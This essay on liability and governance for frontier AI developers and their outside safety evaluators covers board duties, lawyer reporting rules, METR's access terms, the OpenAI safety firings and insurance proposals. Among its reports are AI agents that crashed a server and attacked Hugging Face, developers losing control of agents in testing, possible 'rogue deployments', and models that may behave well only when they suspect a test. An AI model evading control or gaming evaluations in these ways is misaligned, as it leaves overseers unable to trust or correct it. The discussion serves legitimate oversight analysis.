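Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' profits. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If the board gets the balance wrong, the people affected can't sue, and shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so a pension fund could qualify. The fund would then have to challenge a decision on which the board has wide leeway, as experts told the Associated Press in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

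OpenAI's board accepted a stricter rule in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in return for a list of undertakings. On safety and security, directors of the operating company may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when the model is below the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board.

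A director who admitted approving a release to please investors would clearly have breached this rule. But a director can nearly always describe an early release as good for the mission, perhaps by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise release first.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sends disputes to a court in San Francisco but sets no penalty for breaking an undertaking. OpenAI's deputy general counsel signed it on the nonprofit's behalf, and no director is personally a party. The memorandum records that the state relied on information OpenAI had asserted was accurate in all material respects. If that information was false, the state could argue that it is no longer bound by its promise not to object.

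Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and the committee's members are part-time.

Not For Private Gain also describes the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack followed that month. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this.

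A shareholder would struggle to win an oversight claim on those facts. The committee is a reporting system, which rules out the first kind of failure, and the second requires proof that directors knew of the warnings. Knowledge would be easier to prove after another incident. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the directors can hardly claim not to know that now. Similarly, much of the case against Boeing's directors concerned what they did between the two crashes.

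| Board | Who could sue its directors over bad oversight | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Delaware's attorney general, for its beneficiaries; California's, over its charitable assets | Officials have little staff time and must get the evidence from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's operating company | Its shareholders, on the company's behalf, including the nonprofit | The boards overlap, and other holders want the company to grow |
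| Anthropic | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | A buyer generally can't sue over events before the purchase |

In the first row, unusually, an official can act for people who own no shares, which the ordinary oversight duty doesn't allow. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware began to use this position a year after approving the restructuring, when its justice department served OpenAI with a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack, as Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

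The second row depends on the nonprofit's willingness to sue a company run by mostly the same people. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics, two of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on its board but not the company's. The second of these, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, was appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding another such director.

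Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. The company's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company or a large enough group of long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust, but the public could not. The trustees would therefore insist on honest safety claims mainly because they care about honesty.

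Such trustees may be more reliable than directors who fear lawsuits, but nobody can easily correct them if they aren't. The law professor Jesse Fried and a coauthor call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk," according to Fortune (2026). When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it installed independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fried worries that such guardians may harm both investors and the mission.

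Boards also depend on what managers tell them. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for not being consistently candid with it, and former directors testified in 2026 that he had misled them. After the firing, most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats. Compared with the risk of a staff revolt and the loss of a board seat, the distant possibility of an insured settlement probably has little influence on a director.

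### Reporting up the company

Lawyers might tell the board what managers leave out. After Enron, section 307 of Sarbanes-Oxley ordered the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent public companies before it. The resulting rule, Part 205, took effect in 2003 and covers both staff lawyers and outside firms. It works in steps:

1. A lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation of securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty or something similar reports it to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive.
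2. The chief legal officer investigates and, unless she reasonably concludes that there is no violation, takes steps to get the company to respond properly.
3. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, he reports the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the whole board.

A company can instead set up a special committee to receive such reports, and a lawyer who reports to it has no further duty.

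The definition of "evidence" gives lawyers broad discretion. The duty to report applies only when it would be unreasonable for a competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation was reasonably likely, so a lawyer who merely suspects a violation need not report it. Part 205 also permits but does not require lawyers to tell the SEC about some violations without the client's consent, for example to prevent serious financial harm to investors.

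The SEC's original 2002 proposal went further. It would have required an outside lawyer who got no proper response to an ongoing or imminent violation to resign, notify the SEC and disown any misleading documents, which lawyers called "noisy withdrawal." After strong opposition from the profession, the SEC left this requirement out of its *Final Rule* and proposed a milder alternative, in which the company would announce the resignation. Under one version of the plan, the company's chief legal officer would also have had to tell any new lawyer that the last one had left for "professional considerations" (New York Legal Ethics' *Proposed SEC Standards*). The SEC never adopted either proposal.

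The SEC has barely enforced the rules it did adopt for lawyers. By June 2022, nearly 19 years after the rules took effect, it had never brought a case for failing to report misconduct up the company, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (2022). It's hard to believe that every lawyer complied through the 2008 financial crisis, even if lawyers usually comply. Violations are also hard to detect, because the evidence is in confidential legal files. Injured investors can't enforce the rules themselves, because Part 205 gives them no right to sue. More generally, the SEC has traditionally disciplined lawyers for knowing misconduct and not for honest advice that proved wrong (Carlton Fields).

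Part 205 now covers lawyers who do securities work for Anthropic, but not OpenAI's lawyers while OpenAI has no publicly registered securities. Even at a listed developer, a lawyer who only clears system cards might argue that she doesn't practice before the SEC, and that a false claim about biological weapons matters to the public but not to investors.

### Kaye Scholer and Lincoln Savings

Regulators have occasionally made a law firm pay. Lincoln Savings and Loan, a California lender run by Charles Keating, failed in 1989, costing taxpayers more than $2 billion. The New York law firm Kaye Scholer had represented Lincoln in its dealings with bank examiners. In March 1992 the federal Office of Thrift Supervision accused the firm of knowingly helping Lincoln break the law. Among other things, the agency alleged that Kaye Scholer had told examiners to send their requests through its lawyers,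 then misled them about why Arthur Andersen resigned as Lincoln's auditor.

The regulator demanded $275 million and moved to freeze Kaye Scholer's assets. Within a week the firm agreed to pay $41 million, and two partners accepted a lifetime ban on representing banks (Los Angeles Times' *Lincoln Savings' Law Firm to Pay U.S. $41 Million*, 1992). A law firm has few assets besides its people and clients, and both can leave quickly once its bank accounts are in doubt. The settlement therefore shows how much pressure a regulator can apply, but not whether the charges were true. Jones Day, another of Lincoln Savings' law firms, said it settled because it couldn't risk losing a $200 million lawsuit, not because the allegations had merit (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

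Lincoln's investors also sued its professional advisers. The Los Angeles Times' *Recovering From Keating* reports that five law firms had paid the investors about $56 million of the $256 million recovered, and two accounting firms had paid $30 million. These lawsuits predated the *Central Bank* ruling on aiding and abetting, so the same investors would probably recover much less from lawyers today.

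Kaye Scholer replied that it had acted as Lincoln's advocate and had to keep Lincoln's secrets. *Keeping Quiet in the Face of Fraud*, a Los Angeles Times commentary on the case, accepts that the firm had this duty. But the more serious charge was that the firm had made misleading statements of its own. Keeping silent about a client's past fraud is different from telling an examiner that the auditor left for harmless reasons. If Larkfield's counsel falsely assured an IVO that Oster had full access, she would have no better excuse than Larkfield. Penalizing her for that wouldn't require her to reveal any secrets.

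### Would clients stop telling their lawyers the truth?

Making lawyers liable for their clients' false claims could backfire. Much of lawyers' value as gatekeepers comes from quietly talking clients out of bad ideas. But a manager who expects counsel to report him may stop telling counsel anything important. The lawyer then can't warn him that a sentence is misleading, and more false claims may get through than before. Lawyers depend more than auditors on what people choose to tell them, because auditors can demand the ledgers.

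Supporters of a reporting duty reply that lawyer-client secrecy already has limits. Under the crime-fraud exception, a client can't keep its conversations with a lawyer out of court if it used the lawyer's help to commit or hide a crime or fraud. A Larkfield manager who asks counsel to help disguise Oster's two days of access may already lose that protection, so a reporting duty would take little more away from him.

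This answers only part of the objection. The exception lets a court see certain conversations after somebody has sued, but it doesn't make lawyers report anything or cover a client who describes a past mistake and asks what to do about it. If an engineer tells counsel that last month's risk report left out a group of people with unfiltered access to the model, that conversation would usually stay privileged, and it is the most useful kind for getting the report corrected. A duty to tell the government about it would discourage such conversations much more than the exception does.

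Some states have already gone further than the exception. New Jersey requires lawyers to warn the authorities when necessary to prevent a client's illegal or fraudulent act from causing death, serious injury or substantial financial harm. Companies there still hire lawyers, so the worst predictions were wrong, but no one has measured what those companies withhold from their lawyers. California, where most of the leading developers are based, allows lawyers to reveal a confidence only to prevent a crime likely to cause death or serious injury. A violation of SB 53 isn't a crime, so Larkfield's counsel generally wouldn't be allowed to warn the state about a false system card.

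Reporting inside the company is much easier to defend. Counsel's client is Larkfield, not the manager who wrote the card, so she can take Oster's memo to the board without betraying anyone. The manager may still become more guarded with her. The rule could limit this effect by covering only documents that contradict a safety claim the company is about to publish, such as an evaluator's objection or a record of a failed test. Counsel would not have to report what people told her in conversation.

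Such a rule would also make the directors' duty more effective. Once the minutes recorded that Oster's memo had reached the board's safety committee before publication, a director who left the sentence about Oster unchanged would have consciously ignored a warning, and exculpation does not cover that kind of failure. Insurers would still probably pay any settlement, but few directors would want to explain those minutes in court. Evaluators could also send their objections directly to the board instead of relying on the client's lawyer.

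## How outside evaluators of AI models work today

An evaluator can warn a developer's board only about problems it has had a chance to find. The developer decides what the evaluator sees and for how long, and often has some control over what the evaluator publishes. Those terms affect how much blame an evaluator deserves if a model it reviewed turns out to be dangerous.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

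METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, mainly studies whether AI agents could cause serious harm on their own. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. These companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, but most of its money comes from donors. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR (2025) had estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million well in 2026.

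Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023 with philanthropic grants, looks for signs that a model is scheming against its developer or users. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests how much models could help with dangerous biology. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test some models before release under agreements with developers. Large consulting and accounting firms are also entering the field. Accenture, which grew out of the consulting business of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, is one of Anthropic's evaluators, along with METR and SecureBio, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

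METR took no payment for its latest assessment of Anthropic, which removes the most obvious source of capture, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to do the work. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job and no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to stay off that client's audit.

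These ties are a concern because the volunteers in Moore and colleagues' experiment sided with their clients even when they were paid a flat fee. METR's donors may influence it in the opposite direction, since people who fund research on catastrophic AI risk may be more inclined to believe that the risk is high. Nobody has measured either influence.

### Time, access and approval

Oster had two days with Larkfield-3, but METR often gets weeks with a model. It had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. However, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report, and METR said no other report on its website had needed such approval.

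Developers had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a one-month assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. They could approve which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to a thread reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR still concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without humans knowing.

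Developers also publish some evaluators' findings in their system cards. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that Apollo had tested an early version and advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in the later version it released. Larkfield could have treated Oster's memo the same way.

OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended, with evaluators using their own methods to test a particular ability. For GPT-5, the abilities tested included deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. Even with this freedom, an evaluator that tests only for hacking can't be expected to notice a danger in biology.

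Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers typically negotiate separate terms with each evaluator, rarely publish those terms, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A reader who sees "METR tested the model" in a system card therefore usually can't tell how much METR was allowed to do unless METR or the developer explains it.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to several developers' secrets is an attractive target for hackers, and a leak could expose it to a lawsuit even if its safety findings were correct.

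### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. On October 15, the company announced that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

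METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Сизов (2026) reports these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* and adds that METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

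METR's November 5 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was the first big publication after the announcement, and it had much broader redactions. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, interviewing around 15 employees and reviewing internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

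Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The work had begun in August, so an older agreement may have applied. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe which important evidence was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment of evidence they can't see.

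A second METR report from the same day shows why seeing the private evidence matters. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

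The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it is hard to call false. But many readers would probably have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR could tell the public this because it had access to the private report and the right to publish. It faced no obvious legal penalty for staying quiet, which is some evidence that a gatekeeper can correct a misleading impression without the threat of liability. METR is an unusual gatekeeper, though, because donors pay it to inform the public.

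### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what the developer's employees are willing to tell them. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The researcher Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

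OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not give further details about what they had done or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

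Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, although the company had given her that access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press.

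In a joint letter published on October 8, they worried that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. That does not seem to have happened immediately. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several new vulnerabilities. But they may have finished testing before the firings.

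The two accounts are at least partly compatible. Korbak's job could have been to talk to METR, and he could still have shared something that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what he shared and what the rules allowed. The effect on other employees may be similar either way, because an engineer who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak losing his job has reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

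California's SB 53 doesn't clearly protect employees who talk to outside evaluators. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. A contract that tells employees in writing what they may share and promises not to punish them for sharing it would protect an evaluator better.

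### What each level of access lets an auditor conclude

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They also suggest how much an auditor could fairly be held responsible for, as the last column of the table shows.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can conclude | What it could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the developer tells it | How a particular system performed | Competent tests and an honest account of their limits |
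| AAL-2 | More private information and less of the developer's word | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Problems visible in the records it received |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The same, with more confidence | Failing to check important things the developer told it |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect serious deception | That the developer did not deceive it in any significant way | Missing such a deception |

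Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice when they wrote, in January 2026, and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's new access to Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. (Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo or other organizations that could benefit from more auditing.)

Suppose Larkfield gives Oster a forged log showing that Larkfield tested the model without safeguards. At AAL-1, Oster can't independently check the log, so holding it liable for believing Larkfield would punish it for something it couldn't prevent. Oster might reasonably respond by refusing to evaluate anyone who won't provide more access, but at present it would probably lose the work. But Oster did know that it had only two days and a safeguarded model, so it could have objected, without further access, to a sentence that hid those limits.

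Evaluators already ask developers to confirm facts that evaluators can't check themselves. During its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" on the assumptions behind METR's assessment, but METR couldn't publish the answers. Financial auditors similarly obtain a signed letter from managers, though auditing standards don't let them rely on the letter alone. If an evaluator published its checklist and the answers, a court could more easily separate the developer's false statements from the evaluator's mistakes.

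Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. An evaluator's liability should therefore cover only the version it tested, as of the test date. If Larkfield updates the model a month after Oster's test but leaves Oster's name in the card, Larkfield is mostly responsible for the resulting error.

### Could a court judge an evaluator's care?

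Courts usually decide whether a professional was careful by hearing from other members of the profession. In a case about AI evaluation, there would be few such witnesses, and they would not have standards as detailed as auditors' to apply. Many of the best qualified would have worked for the developer or a competing evaluator, or have friends at one.

In its early years, METR had to clarify that its informal tests of GPT-4 and Claude were not audits. An evaluator's duty depends partly on what it agreed to do, so unclear descriptions of the job make negligence harder to judge.

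A court could still recognize some failures easily. It could find out whether an evaluator tested the version named in its report, ran the tests it claimed to have run, and disclosed that the safeguards were on. It could also look at how a conclusion changed. METR published both its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. If an evaluator instead softened a private draft after a call from the developer, without finding new evidence, even a judge who knew little about AI would have reason to be suspicious.

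Test recognition is a harder problem because it can lead even a careful evaluator to the wrong conclusion. Models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested, and a model that misbehaves only when it detects no such signs could pass a well-designed test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, disclosed that the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested.

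Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. An evaluator runs 200 scenarios, and the model suspects a test in 96% of them. It might misbehave only in the other eight, and the chance that it behaves well in all eight is about 66%. If the model never suspected a test, the chance of 200 clean results would be about one in 28,000. An evaluator who ignored test recognition would therefore be far too confident in a clean result.

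The problem may be less serious than this, because a model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. But an evaluator needs some way to find out whether the suspicion changed the behavior. It can read the model's reasoning, if the developer allows that, or make its scenarios more realistic. A court could reasonably expect an evaluator to try these methods and report how often the model suspected a test. Strict liability would in effect require the evaluator to guarantee the result, which a court could not reasonably expect.

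METR's study of Anthropic contains some claims that a court could check and some that it couldn't. METR estimated that scores on a set of benchmarks were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Another statistician with the data could redo that calculation, but the result depends on the method. METR's own alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. An evaluator who published only the 2.9 could mislead readers even though the calculation was correct.

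METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and said this guess was substantially uncertain. Recalculating the benchmark scores wouldn't show whether it was right, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR's view that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year is partly a forecast. If progress slows next spring, that alone won't show whether METR was careless or something happened that a careful evaluator couldn't have foreseen. A court would do better to treat the forecast like an opinion under *Omnicare* and ask whether METR believed it and was open about its basis.

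The redactions make this harder for outsiders but not necessarily for a court, because judges can examine trade secrets under confidentiality orders. An evaluator may have done most of its work on the developer's laptops and left its notes there. Under a due-diligence defense, it would then have to prove it was careful using files that the developer holds, so its contract should guarantee it a secure copy of them.

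### What evaluators could pay, and who would quit

The $71 million that METR raised is a lot for a nonprofit evaluator, but it is small compared with the damages a catastrophe could cause. It is about 7% of the $1 billion in property damage at which California counts a risk as catastrophic, and about 0.3% of the $22.5 billion that investors might claim in the earlier example of a false statement in Anthropic's share offering. A judgment as large as the €60 million one that the Toulon court provisionally imposed on TÜV Rheinland would take most of it.

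Even these comparisons overstate METR's ability to pay. The $71 million is in commitments, so some of it may arrive over several years, and METR needs it for research. Donors might also stop giving if they expected their money to go to plaintiffs. METR could be in financial trouble long before it lost a case, since defending one complicated lawsuit could easily cost as much as a year of one of its main projects.

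Gatekeepers that face liability normally raise their fees. An evaluator that charges nothing has no fee to raise, so it would have to absorb the cost, find donors willing to pay for insurance, or start charging developers and lose some of its independence. Coffee's cap is a multiple of the fee, so this evaluator's liability would be capped at zero. A legislature that wanted to use such a cap for nonprofits would have to base it on something else, perhaps the evaluator's budget.

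Insurance may not be easy to buy either. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have been asking governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurers also have very little claims history for AI evaluators to base prices on.

Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year and could survive damages many times larger than METR could. But it also has more to lose, and AI evaluation is a tiny part of its business, so a company like this would probably limit its liability by contract where the law allowed, or sell a narrower service. Accountants already offer one, called an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, in which they report what they checked and found but give no overall opinion. This could be useful for test scores and access records, but it would not establish whether the model was safe.

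Gatekeeper liability would affect government institutes the least. The federal law that lets Americans sue their government for negligence excludes claims based on misrepresentation, so an injured person would find it very hard to sue the American institute over a mistaken safety report. The institutes could keep testing if private evaluators left, though political pressure might influence them more than a lawsuit would.

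Unlimited liability would probably drive out careful nonprofits first, because they have assets to lose and little or no fee income to compensate them for the risk. A new evaluator with $50,000 in the bank would have little to lose and could keep signing almost anything.

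## Proposals for AI gatekeeper liability and their rivals

Heavy liability could also ruin an evaluator over a mistake that nobody in its field yet knows how to avoid. Langenbucher makes a version of this argument against strict liability for AI gatekeepers, which she notes few people have proposed. She thinks rules designed for auditors fit these gatekeepers badly.

Researchers and lawyers still disagree about what makes an AI system "fair" or "explainable," whereas accountants broadly agree on what "going concern" means. The rules for AI are also changing. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, but the required measure misses some kinds of discrimination, so an auditor could follow the law and still approve a biased product.

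Langenbucher also sees no close equivalent of the financial auditor among AI gatekeepers. Some are consultants, whom nobody expects to be independent of the client. Others certify one product against a narrow list of requirements, and the public may mistake the certificate for approval of the whole system. Many of these firms are new and have no reputation to lose, so they may try to win clients by being lenient.

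That last point seems to support liability, because under Kraakman's second condition, gatekeepers with little reputation at stake most need a legal penalty. The point helps Langenbucher's case only if the new firm is also too poor to pay damages, which it often will be.

### Published methods, accreditation and a committee

Langenbucher proposes that gatekeepers publish their testing methods and standards, so that outsiders could judge what a certificate is worth. The certificate would be brief, perhaps only a score, and would not reveal how a particular client met the requirements. She accepts that competitors could copy a published method, and that publication might lock in standards too early.

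A public authority would accredit gatekeepers, as EU countries do with notified bodies, which must be independent of the companies they assess and of those companies' competitors. The client would set up something like an audit committee to deal with the gatekeeper. Its members would need to follow legal and technical arguments, and Langenbucher admits that independent people who understand AI can be hard to find.

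Independence rules can easily miss conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister, a founder of the company under review, offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also argues that AEF-1 can't remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Even an evaluator that charges nothing can gain from leniency if it leads to another invitation.

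Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers would address that problem more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, which resembles the pooled payment in Gujarat.

### Does Langenbucher's argument cover a lie?

Langenbucher writes mostly about compliance certificates, such as an assurance that a bank's lending software doesn't discriminate. Her argument also applies well to some claims about frontier risk. Whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts is at least as unsettled as whether it is fair, and a careful evaluator could easily give an answer that later looks wrong.

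Langenbucher's argument about strict liability is weak when applied to knowingly false statements. An evaluator that tests for two days and claims three weeks can't blame shifting standards, because nobody needs an agreed definition of a dangerous model to know that the claim is false. A legislature could accept the whole argument and still penalize deliberate lies, or carelessness about simple matters like testing the right version.

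Her brief certificates might even have hidden the problem with Oster's work. If Oster's published method calls for three weeks of testing with the safeguards off, and Oster publishes only a score, readers will assume it followed the method. The certificate should therefore list any departures from the method, which would rarely reveal a trade secret. The committee would have been more useful in Larkfield's case, because Oster could have sent it the memo.

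### Who would pay under each design

The table compares Langenbucher's design with four others.

| Design | Who pays if a safety claim is false | What the gatekeeper gains by leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, accreditation and a committee | The developer, under existing law; the gatekeeper could lose its accreditation | Repeat business and future access |
| Clear liability rules for auditors | The developer for its own falsehoods, and the auditor for its own failures | The same, less the damages it expects to pay |
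| Licensed verifiers whose approval protects the developer | Victims bear more of the loss; the verifier could lose its license | More clients, who value the legal protection |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, if the developer owes damages for an injury | Premiums, less the claims it expects to pay |
| Strict liability for developers alone | The developer, if the model causes harm | Repeat business and future access |

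Brundage and colleagues favor clear liability rules for auditors. Such rules would at least make liability more predictable than it was for TÜV Rheinland.

Legislators can write clear rules for an auditor's conduct, such as requiring it to report which version it tested, even if no one yet knows what a good AI audit looks like. The greater danger is that the few competent evaluators will refuse the work, as the credit raters refused to be named in 2010. A cap on damages would make such refusals less likely.

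### Approval in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers volunteer for oversight by a private body that the government has authorized. Participating developers would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return would get protection from tort lawsuits (civil claims for injury) when customers misuse their models. Several private bodies would compete on cost and technical standards. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly.

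Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that has done most to promote independent verification organizations. Fathom now proposes a weaker form of protection. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* describes it as a rebuttable presumption that the developer met a heightened standard of care. A court would start by assuming that an approved developer had met that standard, and the victim would have to produce evidence that it hadn't.

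If a verifier approved Larkfield-3 based on Oster's two-day test and a customer then used the model in an attack, the victims might have no tort claim against Larkfield under Ball's version. Under Fathom's version, they could use Oster's memo to overcome the presumption, if they managed to get it. A state could still penalize Larkfield for a misleading system card under either version, because Ball's protection doesn't extend to consumer-protection law.

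A certificate that protects a developer in court is worth more than an ordinary endorsement, so developers would have more reason to seek a lenient verifier. Competition among verifiers could make this problem worse, as it seems to have done among credit raters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

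Ball replies that his plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. A strong safeguard would cancel a lenient verifier's authorization and its clients' legal protection at the same time, giving developers a reason to avoid the most lenient verifiers. But officials would first have to notice the leniency, which Gujarat's regulator mostly failed to do.

### Insurers instead of referees

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) argues that verifiers whom developers choose and pay have the wrong incentives. He would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer would have to assess a model's risk before setting a premium, and it would lose its own money if it underestimated that risk.

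The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but leniency would cost an insurer more than it costs an evaluator. Oster can lose at most $5 million in damages, while an insurer that sold $1 billion of cover could lose $1 billion. Insurers also gain when a customer becomes safer after buying a policy. A post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of car insurers, which offer safety training and monitor how customers drive.

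Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that mandatory insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that owes its victims nothing has little to insure. The protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes would therefore weaken Weil's scheme.

Insurance would probably make developers more truthful in private than in public. An insurer can usually cancel a policy if the customer lied about something important when applying, so Larkfield would have a strong reason to admit that Oster had only two days. But the insurer pays for injuries, not for misleading sentences, and wouldn't have to tell anyone what it learned. It might even prefer a vague system card, because detailed admissions help plaintiffs. Requiring developers to publish their premiums, coverage limits and exclusions would partly fix this. If Larkfield paid $20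 million for the same cover that cost a similar rival $5 million, readers would learn something the card had left out.

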